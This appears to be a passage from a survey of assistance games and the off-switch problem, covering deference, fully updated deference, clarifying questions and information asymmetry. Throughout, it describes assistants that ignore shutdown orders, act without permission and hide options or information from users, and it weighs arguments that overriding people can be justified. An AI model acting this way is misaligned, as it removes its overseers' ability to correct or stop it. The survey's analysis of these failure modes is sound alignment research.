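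In Bobu and colleagues' system, a poorly explained correction has little effect on the robot's objective. This keeps the robot from learning something false, but the robot still doesn't learn what the person meant. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature its own noise level, because someone concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pay little attention to the laptop. If a feature varies widely from one demonstration to the next, the robot says it is unsure about that feature and requests demonstrations that take it into account. In simulation and in a trial with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered people's objectives better than random ones did. The robot needs a list of candidate features, so it can notice a feature that the person neglected but not one that its designers left out.

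### Several rounds, mistaken presses and the cost of asking

Because the rounds in Milli and colleagues' simplified model are independent, the robot never has to consider what it would lose by being switched off. Suppose instead that the off-switch game lasts 100 rounds, or until the robot switches off. One plan is worth −1 each time and another is worth +1, but the robot doesn't know either value. It first proposes the plan worth −1, and a perfectly rational human tells it to switch off.

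In a one-round game, the assistant would comply with the instruction to switch off. With 99 rounds left, the other plan might earn as much as 99, while switching off would earn nothing. The assistant therefore does better to stay on, do nothing for the rest of the round, and propose the other plan in the next. The human makes no error, but has only one signal for both "not that plan" and "stop for good", so the assistant ignores the instruction.

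A third answer, "wait", fixes this example by letting the human reject the plan but leave the assistant running. If a rational human chooses the off switch even though "wait" is available, the assistant can infer that none of its other plans is worth anything either, so it loses nothing by switching off. This works only if the human can judge plans that the assistant has not yet proposed. If someone pressed the switch out of fright, the assistant would infer a judgment about its other plans that the person had not made.

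If the human sometimes orders a shutdown in response to a good plan, an assistant that knows this has a reason to ignore shutdown orders, as in the one-round game. The reason is stronger here because a mistaken order loses the benefits of every remaining round. These mistakes are also likely to become more common as plans get longer, because a plan with many branches is harder to evaluate than a single action.

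Designers could try to avoid this by making the assistant assume that the human never errs. It would then keep deferring, but it would also treat every mistake as what the human wants. If the human approved a plan without noticing a harmful side effect, the assistant would conclude that the side effect was acceptable. A better fix is to ask the human only about short, simple steps that people can judge reliably.

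That repair takes up a lot of the human's attention. A household robot that asked permission to lift each mug and rinse each plate would be close to useless. If each question reduced the owner's utility by 0.1, a job of 100 steps would reduce it by 10, which is more than most housework is worth. As in the one-round game, this loss makes the assistant skip the less useful questions, though it may still stop if the owner tells it to. Making the questions easier for the human to answer therefore means the assistant has to ask more of them, and it will more often choose not to ask.

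An assistant that fails to defer may still be fairly safe. In the 100-round example, the assistant ignores the order to switch off, but it drops the rejected plan, pauses and asks about something else. An assistant that skips questions about mugs but stops when told is also fairly safe. For preventing catastrophes, keeping an assistant within this range of behaviour may matter more than meeting a strict definition of deference.

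An assistant has reason to pause when it trusts the human's rejection of a plan and wants to propose another, but not when it thinks the rejection was a mistake. In the refrigerator example, the assistant is almost 99% sure that the job is good after one permission. If the owner then presses the switch, the assistant's confidence falls only to 90%, and the job is still worth about 1.5 on average. If the assistant could ignore the press, it would go ahead with the job its owner had just tried to stop.

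### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that learning undermines the case for assistance games even without these complications, because an assistant that has learned everything it can from people about its goal has no further reason to defer. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection with an AI that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and someone tries to switch it off. The AI should now doubt that people want blue paperclips, but it can't tell which of the other two they want. Letting people switch it off and pursue their own goal may well be better than guessing, but it would be better still for the AI to stay on, find out which of the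 two people want, and make that.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep an agent deferential, since an agent that expects to learn nothing more acts as if it were certain. A forum post, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, therefore argues that an agent's caution depends on how much it still expects to learn, and that this amount falls towards zero quite fast.

Yudkowsky adds that the AI can predict this, and if it expects to eventually know enough to act alone, it already has a reason to avoid being switched off. It will also stop asking, even if it is still uncertain, once asking would lose more value than the remaining information would add.

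In the exchange that Alexander published, Russell replied that the AI in the example could become sure of such a bad goal only if its prior had ruled out everything else. A sensible prior would leave room for what people really want, and the AI would keep acting cautiously and asking permission while it learned. Russell also saw little problem with an AI that stayed on only to observe, if observing was guaranteed to be harmless. If it wasn't, for example because the AI was using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, the AI would again have a reason to let people decide.

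Russell also argued that the prior could be imperfect. If it excluded people's true preferences but included a close substitute, and maximizing the substitute gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would still be far better off than on their own. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could count on so small a loss. In his view, any learning rule that people now know how to write would lead an AI to adopt a goal so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything of value. He granted that a perfect rule would produce an AI that did what people want, but pointed out that the AI still wouldn't let people correct it.

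For Alexander, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. If it couldn't, Russell's replies succeed. The mathematics of deference can't answer this question because it assumes the prior and the human model. A separate question is how much a small error in the human model can distort the result.

### When overriding people is right

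Some defenders of assistance games accept that a fully informed assistant would refuse to be switched off, and don't think this is a flaw. If a toddler in a rage wishes its parents were dead, caring parents don't grant the wish. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* similarly concedes that a well-specified assistant that prevented its own shutdown would be "aligned but not corrigible". A corrigible system cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down.

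This reply is persuasive about parents because they do know better. So does a guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into traffic, which Hornig and Mirsky (2026) use as their example in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*. In their formal model, a leader proposes actions and a follower can block them. The leader can't tell harmful actions from other actions that fall short of the goal, but the follower always can, so it is clearly right to block the harmful ones. Hornig and Mirsky note that real AI systems make mistakes, so a faulty follower might obey a harmful order. It might also refuse a harmless one.

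An assistant with a false model can override its owner just as confidently as one with a correct model, and Milli and colleagues' robots did so when their models were missing features. The toddler reply therefore holds only for an assistant whose model is correct. It doesn't justify letting an assistant override people when nobody has established that its model is correct, which is when people most need the switch.

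An assistant could partly protect itself against this by keeping a small probability that its whole model of the owner is wrong. Say it is sure, within its model, that a job is worth 2 to an owner with β = 1. It also assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the owner having a reason the model can't represent and being certain to press the switch. Under its model, the owner would press by mistake 12% of the time, so it would take seven presses in a row to make the unknown reason the more likely explanation. If the job were worth 20, the probability of a mistaken press would be only about one in 500 million, and a single press would be enough.

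The assistant would then be most responsive to the switch when it thought the stakes were highest, but only because the Boltzmann formula makes high-stakes mistakes rare. If it expected a 12% rate of mistaken presses whatever the stakes, it would still need seven presses in a row before it responded, and it might have finished the task by then.

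## Asking questions and interpreting what people do

Instead of waiting for the owner to press the switch, the assistant could ask what is in the jar and then decide for itself. It can ignore the owner's answer, but if it defers, it has to follow the owner's decision.

### What an answer is worth

The job is still worth +2 with a probability of 80% and −3 with a probability of 20%. Suppose the owner answers correctly with probability q, whatever the jar holds. As with deferring, acting on the answer prevents some of the expected harm (0.6) and loses some of the expected benefit (1.6). Compared with starting at once, the assistant gains

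0.6q − 1.6(1 − q)

If this is negative, the assistant should disregard the answer, and it gains nothing.

| Answers correct | Gain if the assistant must follow the answer | Gain if it may ignore the answer | The same, if asking costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.50 | 0 | −0.10 |

If the owner's answers are less than about 73% accurate, asking doesn't improve the assistant's decision. The answer still carries some information, but the assistant would clear out the refrigerator even after hearing "starter". An error rate of 27% was also the limit for deferring in the off-switch game. Above that rate, deferring does harm, while asking only wastes the owner's time.

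If a question lowers the owner's payoff by 0.1, the answer has to be right at least 77% of the time to justify asking. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this tradeoff into a rule for AI agents. The agent subtracts the burden of each possible question from its expected gain, and asks the question with the highest result only if that result is positive. The burden can depend on what else the person is needed for. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents with several tasks for the same person. If an agent searches for missing information itself, the person is free to help with another task.

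An assistant that looks only one question ahead may ask too little. With an owner who is right 75% of the time, a single question gains the assistant less than the 0.1 it loses by asking. If the assistant asks again whenever the first answer is "starter", and drops the job only if the owner says "starter" both times, it gains 0.24 and loses an average of 0.135 by asking. This works only if the owner's errors on the two questions are independent. An owner who has confused the jar with another one will give the same wrong answer twice.

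Uncertainty should also affect what the assistant does before it can ask. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues describe a robot baking a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere, without knowing which filling the person wants. It makes the dough first, because every pie needs dough. It then leaves the filling until it can ask, or guesses if the wait would be too long. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah described an alternative design in which one module works out what people want and a second then does it. A system divided like this can't plan its work around a question it will be able to ask later. Whether the robot waits still depends on the person, since it has no reason to delay the filling if the answer will be random.

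Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the theory to assistants based on large language models. Their system, REVOIR, lists several guesses at what the user wants, simulates the user's answer to a question under each guess, and asks only if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking. On a benchmark of household planning tasks, it reached preference satisfaction rates of 56% to 59%, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. The users in these experiments were themselves language models, so the results don't show how well the system works with people who answer carelessly.

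REVOIR also allows for users who correct it after it has acted. If corrections are easy, asking first often gains nothing. Acting without asking is sensible when drafting an email, but not when throwing out a sourdough starter, because a correction can't undo that.

### What mistakes and refusals reveal

Noisier answers can be at least as useful as accurate ones. If the owner errs at a fixed rate, the errors only make it harder to tell which option the owner prefers. But a Boltzmann-rational owner errs more often when two options are close in value, so the error rate shows how strongly the owner prefers one. At β = 1, the owner picks the better of two options 62% of the time if it is better by 0.5, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3. A perfectly rational owner picks it every time in both cases, so the assistant never learns how strong the preference is.

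*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) shows that a less rational teacher can be more informative for this reason. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) gives the example of a system that recommends one of two conferences. The system has to know how much more relevant one type of paper is than another, and it can sometimes learn more from a noisy professor than from a nearly perfect one. The exception matters only when the strength of a preference affects the decision and the assistant knows how noisy the person is.

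People may also refuse a good proposal because it is too much trouble to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study assistants that propose changes to something like a program or a design, which the user then accepts or rejects. In their model,

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gain − burden)/β))

where the gain is how much better the user would find the result, and the burden of checking grows with the size of the change. An assistant that leaves out the burden will take the refusal of a large improvement as evidence that the user doesn't want it.

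Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the user will probably reject the proposals that reveal most about this burden. In their worked example, the most informative proposal has less than a one in five chance of acceptance. An assistant therefore has some reason, for the sake of learning, to make proposals that take up its user's effort and are likely to be rejected. Their planner weighs the value of this learning against progress on the task, and in simulations it did better than planners that ignored the burden, provided checking was the main obstacle.

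### Why an assistant might not listen

In the examples so far, hearing an answer has never made the assistant worse off, apart from any utility lost by asking. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general theorem to this effect in 1967, and the philosopher Sven Neth examines whether AI systems would meet its assumptions. The theorem assumes that learning is free and does not change the agent's options or utilities. It also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

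*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that real systems may fail the last two conditions. Designers might want an assistant that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do, but such an assistant sometimes avoids free information because it might be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so real systems will at best approximate it.

An assistant that doubts its ability to update correctly can have reason to avoid hearing even a perfect answer. Suppose it is 99% sure that the jar holds rubbish, but thinks it may react to the owner's answer backwards, going ahead when it hears "starter" and stopping when it hears "rubbish". If the chance of this is above 1.5%, it does better by not asking. The same limit applied to the owner's error rate in the off-switch game. An assistant that is only 80% sure would still want the answer even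 if it expected to misuse it a quarter of the time. Such doubts therefore remove the guarantee, but they affect behaviour mainly when the assistant is already confident.

Neth also objects that the assistant may not be certain to learn the human's actual preferences. The human might lie, be self-deceived or speak over a noisy line. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking her and following her answer is worth 40.5 if the answer always reflects what she wants, but less than 40 if the answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

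Rob meets all of Good's conditions here, so he would never pay to avoid Alice's answer. But at an error rate of 2%, he would book the hotel whatever she said. Neth concludes that valuing information and deferring are less closely linked than Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest.

One reply is that Rob is right to overrule an answer that is probably a mistake. Neth accepts this if Rob's prior is reasonable. However, the off-switch game was supposed to help because people can't be trusted to write down the correct reward function, and writing down a correct prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard. If people sometimes send misleading signals, whether Rob defers depends on that prior. Another reply is that failures to defer would be rare. Neth responds that a single failure could be irreversible and that misleading signals about preferences are common. This is a strong argument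 against a guarantee that Rob will defer, but it doesn't establish how often an assistant with a sensible prior would wrongly overrule people, which depends on the stakes and on how the errors arise.

### Acting and teaching

People also reveal their preferences without being asked, but what an act reveals depends on why the person did it. A literal human does whatever is best for the task, without considering what the assistant will learn. A pedagogic human, or teacher, chooses acts partly for what they convey to the assistant. In the paperclip game, someone who values staples only slightly more than paperclips still makes one of each, because this gets the assistant to make 50 of each. A literal assistant interprets every act as if the human were literal, and a pragmatic one interprets it as if the human were teaching.

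Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate the difference with a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to a third, and a pragmatic robot lowers it to zero. The pragmatic robot is now certain that the grass is forbidden, which may be false if the person was literal. If the person was teaching, the literal robot has learned less than it could have.

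*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) measures how much teaching helps when the human makes mistakes. Earlier methods for solving assistance games gave the robot an optimal strategy only if the human was perfectly rational. The paper's algorithm requires only that the human's choice probabilities depend on how good each action is, given how the robot will later respond. Boltzmann-rational humans meet this condition. The algorithm is also thousands of times faster on some problems.

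In their cooking task, a human and a robot prepare a meal together, and only the human knows the recipe. Each turn, both can add an ingredient or wait. A literal human who wants soup adds any ingredient the soup needs, which may also be in a sandwich. A teacher who wants soup adds tomatoes, which aren't in the sandwich, and one who wants a sandwich waits, because adding anything might confuse the robot. With three ingredients and four possible recipes, the teams made the right meal in these proportions of trials:

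| Actual human | Robot assumes rational teacher | Robot assumes noisy teacher | Robot assumes rational literal human | Robot assumes noisy literal human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Noisy teacher | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Rational literal human | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Noisy literal human | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Whether the human teaches matters more here than whether the human is rational. A noisy teacher succeeds at least 96% of the time with three of the four robots, while a perfectly rational but literal human, who doesn't teach, never exceeds 74%. Noise barely lowers a teacher's success rate but cuts the literal human's by 19 to 38 percentage points. Malik and colleagues found much the same in a follow-up with more kinds of simulated human, including some with a systematic preference for waiting.

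The robot's assumption about the human matters less, except in the last column. A robot that assumes the human is noisy and literal does best with that kind of human but succeeds only 75% of the time with teachers, probably because it treats some of their deliberate signals as mistakes. An assistant can therefore lose useful information by assuming people are more careless than they are.

These teachers are very capable, because they work out the best signal in a game they understand completely and only then make random errors. In a pilot study with 12 people, the robot that expected people to teach it had a clear advantage only on the hardest task, which had five recipes.

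### Which reading is safer

An assistant usually can't tell whether someone is teaching. Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where both players share a payoff, the four pairings rank as follows, from best to worst:

- pragmatic assistant, teacher;
- literal assistant, teacher;
- literal assistant, literal human;
- pragmatic assistant, literal human.

The first and last comparisons hold because each assistant is the best possible partner for the human it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal human does. The human doesn't have to be rational, as long as their teaching meets this condition.

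Milli and Dragan conclude that it may be safer to interpret people literally. The theorem supports this in one sense, because the literal robot's worst result is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's. But it doesn't show that mistaking a teacher for a literal human does less harm than the opposite mistake. In the cooking task with noisy humans, the pragmatic robot, which assumes people are teaching, scores 0.97 with teachers and 0.41 with literal humans. The literal robot scores 0.75 with teachers and 0.48 with literal humans. The literal robot has the better worst case, but on these figures the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than about a quarter of people teach.

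Milli and Dragan's experimental data favour the literal assistant more strongly. They took demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid where some tile colours were safe and others lost them points. Some knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would share in the learner's score. The literal assistant inferred the safe colours more accurately than the pragmatic one even from people who were trying to teach, though the difference in that group was not statistically significant.

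Part of the explanation is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. Real people must therefore have departed from the model in other ways too.

Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's actions better yet be worse for inferring what they want. For example, it might predict acts with only one possible explanation very well but do poorly on ambiguous acts, where the robot needs help working out what the person wants.

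### When no action can redirect the assistant

Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac defend the pragmatic reading in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with an argument about how much control the human has over the result. In one example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns 1 point, and each misplaced block loses 1.

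Suppose the human wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. A literal robot knows that someone who wanted the wide shape would always do this, while someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. If it initially gave the wide shape a probability of b, it now gives it

2b / (1 + b)

When b is 25%, the formula gives only 40%, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. It would also have completed the tall shape if the human had put the first block on top. Whenever b is below 1/3, no action by the human can get this robot to build the wide shape in that step. A more rational human wouldn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality.

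A pragmatic robot considers what the human would do if the human expected a literal robot. Someone who wanted the tall shape would put a block on top, because the literal robot would then be sure of the goal. The pragmatic robot therefore infers from a block at the side that the human wants the wide shape. As the human's noise level falls towards zero, the robot becomes certain of this, however unlikely it first thought the wide shape was.

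The human has to be much more rational when the robot starts with a stronger belief in the wrong goal. In Lazarski and Fisac's reasoning, the human expects a literal robot that makes some random errors. If we set the literal robot's noise level to 1, their formulas imply that a pragmatic robot with b at 25% will change its plan if the human's noise level is below about 0.6. When b is 10%, the limit is about 0.1, and when b is 1%, it is about 0.004.

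The limit falls so steeply because the robot relies on a small difference in incentives. When b is 1%, a person who wants the tall shape gains only 0.017 points by putting the block on top instead of at the side, since the literal robot would almost certainly build the tall shape either way. A block at the side is strong evidence for the wide shape only if people reliably act on that small difference. Lazarski and Fisac show that, when b is below 1/3, the rationality the human needs grows exponentially as the imagined literal robot becomes less noisy. It also grows if that robot becomes almost random.

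They acknowledge Milli and Dragan's concern, but reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In the block task, this responsiveness can make the robot less accurate. With b at 25%, the literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right 75% of the time. The idealized pragmatic robot is always right with a perfectly rational teacher, but only 62.5% of the time with a perfectly rational literal human, because people who want the tall shape put their block at the side half the time and get the wide one. However, anyone who learns the pragmatic robot's convention can get either shape, including the wide one, which the literal robot never builds. When a correction has to work, the pragmatic robot is preferable if its users know the convention and rarely make mistakes.

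### Learning a convention together

People and assistants could also develop such conventions through practice. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that a human and an assistant who start without a shared language can learn to work together over many rounds. In the long run they earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Halving the average shortfall from this 63% level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the two agree in advance on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies.

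The guarantee relies on demanding assumptions about the human. In each round, the human must use all past preferences to compute a good pair of policies, one for each player, and then play the human's policy. The algorithm must also change policies rarely, so that the assistant has time to adapt. The assistant has more freedom, since it can use any learning method that follows a changing target well enough. It also sees both the human's action and the reward after each round.

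This is a different requirement from low noise or mild bias. The theorem doesn't cover someone who switches to a better way of signalling as soon as they think of one, however sensible that may seem, because the assistant may never catch up.

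## Assistants that know more than the human

In the off-switch game, the owner knows the value of the assistant's proposed action and the assistant doesn't, so the assistant loses nothing by letting a perfectly rational owner decide. Real assistants often know things their owners don't, because they read logs that nobody else opens or search the web and return only a summary. When each side has information the other lacks, an assistant can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational owner.

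### An off switch with private information on both sides

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the assistant each observe only part of a randomly chosen state of the world. The assistant has the same three options as in the original game. Both players know the rules of the game, and asking carries no penalty. The paper studies optimal policy pairs, meaning a rule for the human and a rule for the assistant that together earn the most on average.

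In one example, a user wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has code to delete them and knows whether the code is legacy, which works on 1.0, or modern, which works on 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
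| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, running code of an unknown type is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the user agrees. These are the best decisions the user can make without knowing the code's type, and their average value is 1. But the user ends up refusing legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, and allowing it on version 2.0, where it fails.

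The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This raises the average payoff to 1.75, the highest possible for any pair of policies. The best assistant for this perfectly rational user therefore acts without asking half the time. If the assistant and user could pool what they know, the average payoff would be 2.

### More information can mean less deference

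If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss, even if neither of them knows the full state. If the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues show that between these extremes, the assistant does not necessarily defer more as the human learns more.

Their counterexample has three versions of the operating system and two new types of code, with all six combinations equally likely:

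| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask before running code. The user agrees to run it on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which earns 1 on average. A user who sees the full number will also agree on version 1.1, which is right for code B but wrong for code A. The assistant then does best to ask about code B and run code A without asking. This earns 4/3, but the user decides only half the cases despite having more information.

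Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less. In another example, the assistant can fix the bugs in a program, with or without asking first. A novice always benefits from the fix, but an expert benefits only if there are many bugs. An assistant that can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs asks first if there are few or some, and acts without asking if there are many. An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" acts without asking in both cases, because the fix then benefits even an expert slightly on average.

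Messages between the two never lower the best payoff, but their effect on deference is just as irregular. An assistant that can describe everything it has seen can always defer. With a limited vocabulary, one extra message can reduce deference. It may let the assistant tell the user which of two awkward cases has come up, but this works best if the assistant handles a third case alone, so that the user doesn't confuse it with either. (With the payoffs printed in the proof, always asking does equally well, but a small change to one payoff makes the result hold.)

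Messages from the human can increase deference, which Garber and colleagues measure by how often the assistant waits. In one game, letting the human send a single yes-or-no signal raises the share of cases in which the assistant waits from 20% to 40%. But the assistant also starts to act without permission, in 20% of cases, whereas without the signal it switches itself off whenever it doesn't wait. How often the assistant acts without permission matters more for safety than how often it waits.

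A rational user also draws conclusions from being asked. In the file-deletion game, a question means that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues consider a less sophisticated user who decides as if the assistant asked every time. Giving such a user more information can lower the payoff. In one game it falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so an assistant that could choose what this user sees would do better by showing less. The less informed user approves a mixed group of cases because they are good on average, and the assistant switches itself off in the half that contains the bad ones. The better informed user can pick out a subgroup that is bad on average and refuses all of it, including its good cases, even though the assistant could have switched itself off in the bad ones.

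These policies maximize the human's payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff may leave out some of what the human wants, in which case an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximize it may do harm. They leave open how often games like their examples arise in practice. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a related case in which only the AI knows how good its proposals are and only the human knows the human's preferences.

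### Hiding things from a rational human

*The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley thesis, covers both shutdown avoidance and the problem that an assistant may have reasons to control what the human sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) call this second problem observation interference in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. An assistant interferes if it gives the human less informative evidence when another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. Evidence is less informative than other evidence if someone could produce it from the other by blurring or deleting parts, without knowing the true state.

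In their main example, a user asks which versions of CUDA, a package for computing on graphics processors, are available to install. The assistant knows which versions work with the user's other software, but it can communicate only by removing versions from the list. The best assistant therefore has to hide the incompatible versions, even though the user is perfectly rational. The user takes the list at face value and installs a version that works.

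The shortened list is less informative to a user who has no idea why versions are missing, but a user who knows the assistant's policy learns more from it than from the full list, because it also shows which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human and the assistant both play optimally, the assistant never needs to interfere, when interference is judged by its whole policy. If it can send the human everything it knows, it doesn't need to hide individual facts either.

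An assistant with no private information has no need to hide anything from a rational human. In one example, the assistant turns error logging back on so the user finds out whether an installation failed. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on training from human feedback, where a system can have an incentive to hide error messages to get better ratings.

A user who simply picks the better option each time, without trying to teach the assistant, gives the assistant a different incentive, which is to mislead. Suppose the assistant will later have to choose between a graphics machine and an ordinary one for the user, and the right choice will be worth 10. Today only two ordinary machines are available. If the assistant describes them accurately, the user will pick the better one, worth 1, and reveal nothing about graphics machines. If it mislabels one as a graphics machine,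 the user's choice will reveal which type the user prefers. An assistant that starts with no information about this preference gives up 0.5 today on average and gains 5 later. The incentive disappears if the two can talk freely, because the user can state the preference.

### How noise creates a reason to hide things

Noisy choice gives the assistant a reason to interfere even if neither side has private information. Suppose a user has to run a command with one of two flags, or settings. The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that shows only which flag is better. A perfectly rational user gets 4 on average with either document.

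Now suppose the user's noise level is β = 1. With the summary, the right flag is worth 4 on average, and the user picks it 98.2% of the time. With the manual, the user picks it 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1. Knowing that little is at stake makes the user careless, and this loses more than the extra care at higher stakes gains, so the average payoff is 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

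Emmons and colleagues suggest that the manual is also harder to understand, but their calculation doesn't include this. The whole effect comes from the Boltzmann assumption that people err less when more is at stake. If the user picked the wrong flag 10% of the time regardless of the stakes, the manual and the summary would be worth the same.

The incentive also reverses for noisier users. Above a noise level of about 1.3, the manual is better, and at β = 3 it is worth 3.48, compared with 3.17 for the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for single decisions. A sufficiently noisy human always does at least as well with more information, while a nearly rational human does better without information that concerns only how much better the best option is.

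Hiding options works more directly. At β = 1, a user picks an option worth 2 over a single worthless alternative 88% of the time. With ten worthless alternatives, this drops to 42%. An assistant that knows which options are worthless can prevent most of these mistakes by removing those options.

In practice, the assistant may know some things about the options while the user knows others. Emmons and colleagues simulate this with five products, each with two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1. A product's value is the sum of the two. The user sees the first quality of every product and chooses noisily based on it. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can hide up to four products. Hiding the less promising products lets the user benefit from some of what the assistant knows, but it also prevents the user from using what they know about those products.

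If the assistant has seen two of the five second qualities, a nearly random user gets 1.00 on average with the full range and 1.21 when the assistant hides four products. A noiseless user averages 1.33 with the full range, 1.35 with one product hidden, and 1.21 with four hidden. The assistant should hide more products when it knows more about them. If it has seen all five second qualities, even a noiseless user does best with two or three products hidden.

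When the assistant hides four of the five products, the user has only one left to pick. The assistant has made the decision without overruling the user, so a count of how often it overruled them would miss this loss of control.

### Service or failure

Emmons and colleagues don't regard all interference as bad. On their view, a good summary or shortlist helps the user. Their assistants share the user's goals and hide things only for the user's benefit. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs about the world.

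To choose well what to show, the assistant has to know which options the user would reject and how the user makes mistakes. In the manual example, an assistant that mistakes a user with β = 3 for one with β = 1 will show the summary, and the user loses 0.32 on average. The opposite mistake loses only 0.07. If the assistant doesn't know which user it has, it should show the manual unless it is at least 83% sure that the user is the more careful one.

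The argument for calling interference a failure is that people may need the hidden information to notice the assistant's mistakes. If the assistant wrongly thinks a version of CUDA is incompatible and leaves it off the list, a user who might have tried it anyway won't know it exists. The assistant won't discover its error from the user's choices either, because the user can't choose a version that isn't listed. An off switch also helps little if the user would need the hidden information to see a reason to press it.

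Emmons and colleagues propose that future systems could show when they are interfering and let users override it. A summary with a link to the full manual would do both. This seems like a better default than trusting the assistant's estimate of how careful its user is, though a careless user may never follow the link.

### Uninformed and irrational humans

An uninformed human makes the best decision the evidence allows and would do better with more evidence. An irrational human can have all the evidence and still decide badly. The file-deletion game shows how the two problems interact if we compare the rational user with one who has a noise level of β = 2. These are the average payoffs:

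| Arrangement | Rational user | User with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant always asks, without naming the code type | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Assistant runs legacy code and asks about modern code | 1.75 | 1.56 |
| Assistant names the code type and always asks | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| User reports the version and assistant decides | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Without messages, the second arrangement is best for both users, and at every noise level. Missing information alone is therefore enough to make the assistant bypass the user here. It leaves the rational user 0.25 worse off than if the user and assistant pooled what they know, and noise leaves the other user a further 0.19 worse off.

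Either player can close the information gap by telling the other what they know. The rational user does equally well whichever player shares, and so can keep every decision without losing anything. The noisy user gains almost nothing from learning the code type, but gets the full payoff of 2 by reporting the version correctly and letting the assistant decide. If this user kept the decision, they would lose 0.42 on average, so an assistant that maximizes the shared payoff would ask for the version number instead of asking for permission.

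## Systematic biases compared with random errors

The humans in the previous sections mostly made random mistakes. Real people also make the same mistake again and again, and watching them for longer doesn't correct for that.

Suppose the owner of the household assistant rates the same job many times, and the ratings scatter around its true value with a standard deviation of 3. A single rating is typically off by about 3, but the average of 100 ratings is typically off by only 0.3, because independent errors in opposite directions largely cancel. Now suppose every rating is also 2.5 too low. The average of 100 will then be 2.5 too low, give or take 0.3. An assistant that models only random error will calculate an uncertainty of about 0.3, although its estimate is off by about eight times as much.

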